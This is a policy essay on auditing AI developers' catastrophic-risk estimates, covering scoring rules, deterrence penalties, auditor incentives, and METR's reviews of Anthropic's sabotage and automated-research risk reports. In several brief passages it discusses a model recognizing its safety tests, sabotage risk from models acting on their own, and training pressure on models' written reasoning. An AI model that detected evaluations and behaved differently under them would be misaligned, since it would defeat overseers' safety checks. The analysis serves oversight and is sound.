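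In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misdiagnosed the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Slovic and colleagues blame poor training and a badly designed control room.

The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and the accident was of this kind. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding, but the NRC did not act in time. An audit is of limited use if it only corrects the number in a report and nobody acts on the dangers the report describes.

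The accident is some evidence that the study's overall estimate was too low, but it could also have been bad luck. The study had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor, and American plants had operated for several hundred reactor-years by the time of the accident. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years is about 2%, compared with about 18% if the rate were ten times higher.

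Even so, the accident encouraged people to use the method. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) dates the nuclear industry's adoption of probabilistic risk assessment to the years after Three Mile Island. When the NRC published a draft successor to the study in 1989, it commissioned a formal peer review of the draft's methods and conclusions.

Lewis and colleagues had the advantage of records of how often pumps and valves fail, but still could not say whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. AI auditors will probably be in the same position more often. They may still be useful by showing that a developer's estimate is too precise, even if they can't offer a better one.

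### Looking for what is missing

Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that listing every path to an accident is impossible in principle. They ask instead for reasonable assurance that the omitted paths contribute little to the risk. Several methods can bring an analysis closer to this assurance, but none guarantees it.

One way to find routes to catastrophe that a developer has missed is to have an independent team list the routes it can think of before reading the developer's report. The car experiment suggests that the report's structure would otherwise limit what the team thinks of. Comparing the two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many routes both have missed. Suppose the developer lists 20 routes and the team lists 15, with ten in common. The team found half of the developer's routes. If it is equally good at finding all routes, its 15 are about half of the total, which must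 be about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing.

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that every route is equally easy to find and that the two teams search independently. In practice both teams will find the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones, so the number missing is likely to be higher than the estimate. Teams who read the same research may also miss the same routes.

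Independent teams may also produce widely different risk estimates for the same facility, as teams analysing an ammonia plant did, and an auditor would not know which estimate to believe.

Ord and colleagues also recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments. Their example is a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Its first argument was that any such black hole would quickly decay. The second was that a black hole that didn't decay would keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. The third, in case both of these were wrong, was that a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

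Several arguments for safety, like several safeguards, protect much less well when they can all fail for the same reason. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that it would not try to, and that safeguards would stop it. If the evidence for each argument comes from tests that the model can recognize, that one flaw could undermine all three.

Adversarial review is a third remedy. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two then criticize each other's work over several rounds. This gives someone a reason to look for omissions, which the auditors interviewed by Griffith and colleagues seem to have lacked. However, people who want to find danger are also biased, and may exaggerate a weak scenario. If they find nothing, it is hard to tell whether the analysis was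 sound or they missed its flaws.

Lewis and colleagues describe how criticism can fail even when there is plenty of it. Anyone could comment on reactor safety, and the good comments were lost among the rest. Some of the NRC's staff became defensive and kept defending one calculation that the reviewers considered indefensible. A developer under constant public attack could easily react the same way to an auditor's objections.

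Safety engineers have started to more systematically record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument. If an operator claims that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, for example, one defeater is that the wind may be much more turbulent higher up. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, which makes them hard to audit and creates opportunities to game the audit.

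One proposal is to use a standard card, based on 16 criteria, for each doubt. The card records who raised the doubt, what prompted it, which part of the system it affects and how serious it could be. It also records how the engineers responded, what risk remains and what would justify looking at the question again. Engineers keep the arguments they rejected as well as the ones they accepted.

Such a record would show an AI auditor whether the developer had considered a danger and dismissed it for a bad reason, which a finished risk report may not reveal. It would also preserve doubts from one year to the next, so that a new auditor could check whether an assumption that was reasonable for last year's model still held. A short list of doubts about a complicated system could also mean that nobody had looked very hard.

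A developer that knows auditors will read its cards may fill them with minor doubts that it has already resolved. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in only two case studies and have not yet tested whether reviewers who use them find more flaws.

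## Whether an audit gives the developer reason to report an honest number

Most of the errors described so far were honest mistakes. But an AI developer may also publish a risk estimate lower than the one it believes, because a low number can help it release a model sooner or keep regulators away. A proper scoring rule discourages this, and the last premise of the substitution claim is that an audit does too.

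### A process score does not reward honesty

Suppose an auditor examines a developer's evidence and decides that any estimate of the annual risk between 0.1% and 1% is defensible. The developer believes the risk is 1% but would gain from publishing a lower figure. A competent analysis that arrives at 0.1% would pass the audit just as one that arrives at 1% would, so the developer reports 0.1%.

We can write the developer's payoff from reporting a probability f as

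payoff = A + B(f),

where A is the value of passing the audit and B(f) is the benefit of publishing f. A is the same for every f in the accepted range, and the probability that the developer believes does not appear in the formula at all. The best report is whichever accepted number brings the largest benefit. A developer that believes 1% and one that believes 0.1% will both report 0.1%, and readers cannot tell them apart. A process score is therefore not a proper scoring rule, however competent the auditor is.

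The audit still limits how low an estimate the developer can report, since an estimate of one in a million would not pass. Better evidence also narrows the range of estimates the audit accepts, as extra trials of the safeguards would in the worked audit. But the range will probably stay wide for the chance that a model has harmful aims nobody has detected.

The auditor could try to close this gap by making its own estimate and giving better grades to developers whose numbers are close to it. But a developer that believes the risk is 1% and expects the auditor to estimate 0.4% would then get a better grade by reporting 0.4%.

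### What a Brier score would be worth

Scoring the estimate against the outcome would not help much either, even if somebody could collect the money after a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator charged developers $1 billion for each point of their Brier score. A developer that believes the annual risk is 1% would face these charges:

| | If it reports 1% | If it reports 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| After a quiet year | $100,000 | $1,000 |
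| After a catastrophe | $980.1 million | $998.0 million |
| Expected charge | $9.900 million | $9.981 million |

Reporting the honest number saves the developer only $81,000 in expectation for the year, so the developer still has a financial reason to report 0.1% if the lower figure is worth more than that.

The logarithmic score would give a stronger incentive. At the same price per point, honesty would be worth about $14 million a year. That is still less than a company might gain by releasing an important model a few weeks earlier.

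The regulator could charge more per Brier point, but small misreports would still cost the developer little because the expected penalty grows with the square of the misreport. Suppose a developer that believes the risk is 1% gains $50 million by reporting 0.1%, and smaller reductions earn proportionally less. To keep the report within 0.1 percentage points of the developer's belief, the regulator would have to charge about $2.8 trillion per point. A developer that honestly reported 1% would then owe about $280 million after every year without a catastrophe, and no company could pay what it would owe after a catastrophe.

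Scoring would give the developer only a weak incentive to report an honest estimate of catastrophe risk. An audit might give a stronger one, even if only a few kinds of misreport reliably led to penalties.

### When the threat of punishment is enough

Misreporting stops being profitable when

d × L > V,

where d is the chance that the auditor detects the misreport, L is the penalty and V is what the developer gains from the lower number. If the developer gains $50 million and the auditor has a 20% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $250 million.

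This assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if the auditor catches it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models audits of the reasons someone gives for a proposed action, assumes instead that the developer loses the gain if caught. The penalty then only has to exceed V(1 − d)/d, or $200 million in the example. The right assumption depends on whether the auditor catches the misreport before a release, when the auditor can still stop the release, or a year later, when the developer may already have made its money.

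| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the $50 million | Penalty needed if it loses the $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 20% | $250 million | $200 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | $950 million |
| 1% | $5 billion | $4.95 billion |

The model also includes the cost of preparing each kind of analysis. (The printed condition reverses the two costs, apparently by mistake.) If a convincing false analysis costs $10 million more to prepare than an honest one, the penalty needed in the second version of the example falls from $200 million to $150 million. A demanding auditor can therefore discourage misreporting both by detecting more of it and by making it more expensive to hide.

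Auditors can also wrongly accuse honest developers. If an audit has a 20% chance of catching a real misreport and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer, misreporting raises the chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million / 0.15, or about $333 million. An honest developer would then face an expected penalty of almost $17 million.

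Penalties under current California law fall far short of these amounts. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the state's law on advanced AI, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. But lawmakers cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. With a 20% chance of detection, a $1 million penalty deters a misreport only if the developer would gain less than $200,000 from it. Lost customers and damage to the company's reputation would add to the deterrent, perhaps by much more than the fine.

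The law also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% can argue that its figure was reasonable because an auditor accepted it. The statement would still not have been made in good faith, but someone would have to prove what the developer believed.

### Which misreports an auditor can catch

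Some misreports leave evidence. If the developer omitted unfavourable trials, the records may show them. If its staff calculated a risk of 1% in an internal memo and the developer published 0.1%, an auditor who reads the memo can ask for an explanation.

The auditor's chance of finding such evidence depends heavily on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out the four levels of assurance that Bodkin and colleagues discuss. At the first level, auditors work for a few weeks and take most of the company's statements on trust, so they cannot detect deliberate concealment. At the second, they gather their own evidence and can catch a company that reports only its favourable test results, but they still assume that it is not actively deceiving them.

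Auditors can detect most concealment only at the third level, which would require years of continuous access, including to internal messages about safety. The proposal describes this level as very difficult today and the fourth, meant to withstand even well-funded cheating, as infeasible. It recommends the first level as a minimum for all leading AI developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Audits at these two levels could improve developers' work considerably, but according to the proposal they provide little protection against a developer determined to lie.

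Several of its suggestions would make detection more likely. Auditors could sample logs at random and compare public documents with private ones, as METR has done with one developer's figures. Employees could have protected ways to report concealment and be rewarded for reporting it. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors could assume the worst, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence. California's law would help with later checks because it requires a developer that removes sensitive material from a published report to keep the full version for five years.

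A judgment that staff have deliberately lowered is much harder to catch. In the worked audit, the auditor accepted anything from 10% to 60% for the chance that a skilled group would cause a catastrophe after getting past the safeguards. Suppose the staff believe 41% but write 10%. The estimated annual risk falls from 0.046 to 0.012, which is below the developer's limit for release. The staff have hidden no trials and made no arithmetic mistakes, so the auditor can find evidence of the change only if somebody wrote down the higher figure or is willing to talk about it.

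If the chance of detecting such a judgment is 1%, the table above implies a penalty of about $5 billion. A regulator that imposed such a large penalty on weak evidence would sometimes ruin an honest company. It would also give staff a strong reason never to put their real beliefs in writing, which would make future misreports harder to detect.

Auditors could create some of the missing evidence by collecting analysts' individual estimates in confidence before anyone drafts the report. If the analysts' median was 1% and the company later published 0.1%, the company would have to explain what changed. This would work less well if managers told the analysts what to write, or if the analysts had already convinced themselves that the convenient number was right.

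### Auditors have incentives too

An auditor who finds a misreport also needs a reason to disclose it. In most industries, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, who may lose the client after an unfavourable report. The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from audits of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat, India, have had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year and measure their emissions. The rules set severe penalties for auditors who cheated, but plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out properly, so some auditors were presumably inventing their measurements.

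*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work. Engineers from independent colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

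The engineers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system to check the audits' accuracy. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, including 73% with readings just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

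The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, however, and suspiciously many particle readings still fell just below the limit.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. A few plants with extremely high readings under the old system contributed to this result, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings that met the standard did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It seldom closed plants or cut off their electricity for small violations, but often did so when plants exceeded the limit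 more than tenfold.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomize this change separately. They also expect some of the reforms to work poorly alone. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who depended on the plant for future work would have a reason to be lenient even with some checks.

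The results apply only partly to AI. Regulators could copy the random assignment and central payment of auditors. Re-inspection is harder to copy because it relied on a quantity that a second person could measure. An engineer could take a reading from the same chimney a few days later and see whether the auditor's figure was roughly right. A second team could likewise repeat an AI developer's safeguard tests. But if that team re-examined an estimate of catastrophic risk, it would produce only a second opinion, and paying auditors to match it would reward them for agreeing with each other.

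Several proposals would make AI auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that a regulator should choose the auditor or pay from a central fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring AI companies to pay into a protected fund without letting them choose their evaluator or influence the result. It cites American drug regulation, under which companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992.

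*Frontier AI Auditing* also favours moving away from direct payment, because an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still hope for more work from the developer. Another difficulty is that few organizations can audit an advanced AI developer, and some of their experts own shares in the companies. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Auditors would also need time to learn how each developer works, so assignments might have to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

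An independent auditor has less reason to tolerate omitted trials or a misleading summary. But the auditor still cannot tell which number in the accepted range the developer believes unless the developer has something at stake in the number it reports.

### Scoring developers on what can be checked

Scoring the developer on related forecasts that can be checked against outcomes is one way to give it a reason to report an honest number. For example, before a round of testing, the developer could forecast how often outside experts will defeat its safeguards.

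These forecasts would provide a much stronger incentive for honest reporting than a Brier score for catastrophes. Suppose a developer makes 100 forecasts a year, believes the probability is 30% in each case and reports 20%. Each misreport raises its expected Brier score by 0.1², so together they raise its expected total by 1 point. That is about 12,000 times the increase from reporting a catastrophe risk of 0.1% when it believes the risk is 1%. At a modest penalty of $1 million per point, misreporting the 100 forecasts would cost the developer an expected $1 million.

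The auditor should choose the questions, so that the developer cannot pick easy ones. Someone other than the developer should also measure the outcomes. If a developer has forecast ten serious attempts at misuse, it can lower the recorded count by looking for them less carefully.

Even then, a developer could forecast its test results honestly and still shade its estimate of catastrophic risk. The regulator could limit this by requiring the developer to calculate the final estimate from its scored forecasts, using a formula they had agreed on in advance. In the worked audit, the developer would have to use its scored forecasts for the number of attempts and the safeguards' failure rate. It could still choose its own number for the chance that a failure leads to catastrophe, since there is no outcome to score that number against.

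A 2022 forecasting tournament offers a partial test of whether people who do well on checkable questions also judge uncheckable ones well. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-term questions) answered questions about dangers to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk. More accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates; the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

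This means a regulator who hoped to settle the dispute by listening to the most accurate participants would have found them about as divided as everyone else. It does not show that short-term skill is useless for judging long-term risks, because nobody knows which long-term estimates were right. The test was also fairly weak, because superforecasters and experts had similar accuracy and many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Simple rules that assumed no change, or a continuation of the trend, did as well as individual forecasters. More questions will resolve in 2030.

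The tournament also showed that a good general record may not carry over to AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A developer's record should therefore come from questions close to the ones in its risk analysis. Even a good record would not show that the developer had reported its catastrophe estimate honestly.

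### Testing the experts first

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another way to use questions with known answers. Risk analysts have applied his method to volcanoes and nuclear accidents, where they often must rely on expert judgment. Before experts estimate the unknown quantity, they answer test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the analyst does or soon will.

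For each question, an expert usually gives a middle figure, a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 questions, we expect the truth to fall below the low figure once, between the low and middle figures nine times, between the middle and high figures nine times, and above the high figure once.

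If another expert's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, the truth fell outside that expert's ranges eight times instead of the expected two. By the usual statistical test, a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly less than 1% of the time, so Cooke's method gives such an expert little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, it gives more weight to those with narrower ranges, since anyone can capture the truth with very wide ones. The analyst then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

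An auditor could test a developer's analysts in this way with questions about safeguard failures or attempted misuse. The test would help identify analysts whose ranges are too narrow, a fault Lewis and colleagues found in the reactor study. It might also show that an outside expert's estimates deserve more weight than those of the developer's own staff.

Over many test questions, experts can expect to receive the most weight if they state the ranges they believe. But their answer about the probability of a catastrophe will never affect their score, so a well-calibrated employee who wants a low company estimate can answer every test question honestly and then understate that probability. The method therefore provides evidence about experts' ability but very little about their honesty.

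### Predicting what a skilled panel will say

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters an incentive to be accurate on the unanswerable question itself. They work in separate groups, and each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If they expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to look for the truth themselves.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose answers became known. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, a lottery decided the winners.

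The group with prizes for accuracy and the reciprocal group were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the lottery group by almost 0.2 standard deviations. On a second measure, which took account of people's ranges as well as their middle estimates, the group with prizes for accuracy did slightly better than the reciprocal group. This is encouraging, because an incentive that didn't require knowing the outcome worked nearly as well as one that did. But much of the relevant information was public, and participants had good reason to expect the superforecasters to be accurate.

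Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. If the others know that one forecaster will always do careful research, they have a reason to do the same. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number, so the organizers have to keep the teams apart.

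Private information is a more serious problem for AI developers. A forecaster who knows something the other group does not will predict that group's answer less accurately if they use it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. But 50 outsiders have almost no chance of finding a company's unpublished test result. The panel would need access to the developer's evidence, and this again depends on an auditor who can tell whether that evidence is complete.

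The panel may also share a bias. An analyst who believes the risk is 1% but expects the panel to say 0.1% gets a better score by reporting 0.1%. Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters are known to be well calibrated, so nobody should expect them to be biased. This reply is less convincing for AI after the results of the 2022 tournament. Someone who had foreseen the Olympiad result, and knew how sceptical superforecasters were, would have had a reason to report a lower probability than they believed.

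*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market based on the same idea. The market may close at random after any forecast, and it pays most participants according to how close their forecasts are to the final one, so no outcome is needed. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove that, under the paper's assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

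This does not show that real traders would settle on honesty. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) doubts that they would, except insofar as people generally prefer to tell the truth, because nothing outside the market anchors the price. The review discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers eventually paid traders according to final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the results, so their accuracy is not evidence that a market without outcomes works.

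### A hybrid scheme

Each of these methods covers a different part of a risk estimate, so a regulator could combine them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) similarly recommends using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores. There is some support for mixing process and outcome accountability in the ten-month forecasting experiment, where individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those who answered only for outcomes. For an AI developer, a hybrid scheme could have these parts:

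| Part of the scheme | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential estimates from each analyst before drafting | A record of what staff believed | Managers may influence the estimates |
| An assigned auditor, paid from a central fund | Less reason to please the developer | The auditor still does not know the true risk |
| Repeat tests of a sample of results | A check on both the developer and the auditor | Covers only what someone can measure |
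| Scores for forecasts that resolve | A reason to report those forecasts honestly | The developer can shade the other inputs |
| A skilled outside panel with reciprocal scoring | A separate estimate of inputs that have no outcomes | The panel may share a bias |
| Penalties for hiding evidence or an internal estimate | A cost for misreports that leave a record | Shaded judgments may leave none |

The regulator would also have to decide how much weight to give the grades for the analysis and the scores for forecasts. Each could count for half, as they did for the hybrid group, but the forecast scores should probably count for more where the scored forecasts cover most of the risk. It would be better to publish the panel's estimate beside the developer's than to grade the developer against it, because grading would give the developer a reason to copy the panel instead of reporting what its own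 staff know.

None of these parts directly stops a developer from choosing the lowest defensible number. The regulator could do more by removing the reward for it, basing the decision to release a model on the top of the range that the auditor considers reasonable instead of on the developer's own estimate. In the worked audit, that range was 0.012 to 0.067 catastrophes a year and the limit for release was 0.02. A developer that wrote 10% instead of 41% for the skilled group would gain nothing, because the decision would be based on 0.067 either way.

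To release the model, the developer would have to lower the top of the range. With the other inputs unchanged, it could do this by finding evidence that a skilled group that gets past the safeguards has less than about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. It could also improve the safeguards, and either would be more useful than arguing for a convenient number.

Developers would then have more reason to hide unfavourable evidence and to press the auditor for a narrower range. An auditor is more likely to catch hidden evidence than a shaded opinion, and paying auditors centrally would make the pressure easier to resist. The rule would also delay some safe models, particularly where evidence is scarce. It would remove only one reason to publish a low number, since a developer might still want to reassure investors or the public.

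## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Since 2025 METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, usually with access to material that the company had not made public. The reviews show what an auditor can find in practice and how much its findings affect its own opinion of the risk. They cannot establish that auditing makes risk estimates more accurate, because no catastrophe has settled whether the estimates were right.

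### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside reviewer should consider whether the risk report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong the reasoning is and whether any key claims seem wrong, and then recommend ways to reduce the risk. The reviewer should also judge the redactions, including whether the company's stated reasons for them are convincing and whether the hidden material matters to any disagreement. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a separate compliance check, in which a third party assesses whether the company followed the policy's main procedures but does not judge the results.

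Anthropic must obtain an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, although that review may be private. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors. Anthropic must also obtain a review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is a plausible reason. Redactions are significant if they prevent outside readers from judging whether they agree with the report's conclusions.

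Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the Trust can decide that redactions are significant. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers the company selects (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there.

An outside reviewer can criticize a decision but cannot block it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They then send the report to the board and the Trust. The reviewer receives it within the following week and has 30 days to comment, by which time the model may already be in use. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

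These rules meet some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for self-critical thought, since the reviewer is well informed and cares about the reasoning. But another condition is that people don't know the reviewer's views, and staff who answer to the same reviewer several times a year will soon learn them.

### OpenAI's safety cases and the law

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's new safety cases, which are similar to those for aircraft. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Reviews at these points can still prevent harm, whereas reviews of published risk reports often concern models that people are already using. How much the public gains depends on who reads the safety case and whether they can stop the model, as the Nimrod accident showed.

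The law requires less outside scrutiny of risk analyses than either company's policy might suggest. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to analyse severe risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and explain their reasoning in a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They also agree to have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. The evaluators do not have to assess the developer's reasoning.

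California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Neither state requires an independent audit, so a company can comply without anyone outside it checking whether its analysis supports its estimate.

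### METR's first reviews

The table summarizes five of METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports.

| Review | What METR could see | Opinion of the analysis | Opinion of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions, one staff interview | Mostly sound, overconfident in places | Low or very low |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Needed more depth | Low |
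| May 2026 | Internal documents, answers to questions | Did not support the conclusion | Very low |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | Probably low |
| November 2026 | Private report, internal data, about 15 staff interviews | Public account less informative than the private one | Low |

Anthropic wrote the first of these reports as practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

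For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its opinion would depend on. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee, a volunteer, gave an account consistent with the company's, but one such interview offers little protection against concealment.

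The list led to a useful correction. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on how the models wrote out their reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic found the mistake when it had to justify its answer, which supports the premise that people reason better when they are accountable for their process.

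Over about two months of revisions, METR's list shrank from six significant issues and 17 minor ones to three significant and nine minor. Some of the issues on the later list were new. The report had improved by METR's criteria, but nobody can tell whether its risk estimate had become more accurate.

METR graded each major claim for its rigour and the adequacy of the information behind it, and stated separately whether it agreed. It thought Anthropic had argued two claims about the model's behaviour too confidently, but mostly agreed with them. METR called the overall risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later. This may be loose wording, but Anthropic uses the two labels for different levels of risk. If METR had stated a probability, readers could have told which level it meant.

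Anthropic's redactions to the pilot report were small and clearly marked, and METR found them reasonable. Only the redactions about the computing power behind the models and the differences between two models mattered to METR's assessment. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had withheld. Anthropic had the right to check METR's review for confidential material before publication, but made no changes.

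METR (2026) next reviewed a report on the same kind of risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR found the risk low but called for deeper analysis, partly because it doubted how much some of the tests could reveal.

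METR published separate reviews of the February version of this report and a revised version from March. Reviewing both versions is good practice because a developer that fixes the faults an auditor points out might not have found them alone. Readers can better judge the developer's own analysts by the first grade and the current report by the second.

### A staff survey and an inadequate argument

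In May 2026 METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The section covers the risk that AI could take over research in fields such as weapons development, or in AI itself, and make progress dangerously fast. Anthropic judged the risk of a resulting catastrophe to be very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so this conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

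The crucial question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, METR would have had little reason in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to treat the survey as evidence that the chance was very low.

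Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had judged the model less capable on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only the people whose answers suggest danger can bias a survey even if nobody is pressured, because it corrects mistakes that overstate the model's abilities but not those that understate them.

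Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR also thought that the survey's title and wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, it doubted that people could judge AI's effect on their own work. It recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either adding an answer such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

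Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR also pointed out that progress might still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. The lack of full automation therefore might not be enough to make the risk low.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

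METR found the analysis inadequate but agreed with Anthropic's risk estimate. This is reasonable, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but it is a difficulty for the substitution claim. A reader who knew only that METR agreed with the estimate would have thought the analysis better than it was, and knowing only about the criticism would have led them to trust the estimate less than METR did.

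The evidence that persuaded METR also included months of public use, which is close to an outcome. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it released the model in February, so METR's agreement does not show that the company had good enough grounds for its estimate at the time.

METR's grading scheme obscures this problem. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it would make METR significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion. Other evidence had already persuaded METR of Anthropic's conclusion, so it rated the worst flaws only "significant". METR acknowledged that without this evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the flaws critical if the answers were not good enough.

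The same flaw can therefore receive a milder grade because the auditor has learned from other evidence that the estimate is probably right. A process score should depend on the analysis alone. An auditor could instead grade each flaw by how much it widens the range of estimates that the developer's own evidence supports. On that scale, a survey that cannot distinguish 0.1% from 40% would get a very poor grade regardless of what the auditor believed about the model.

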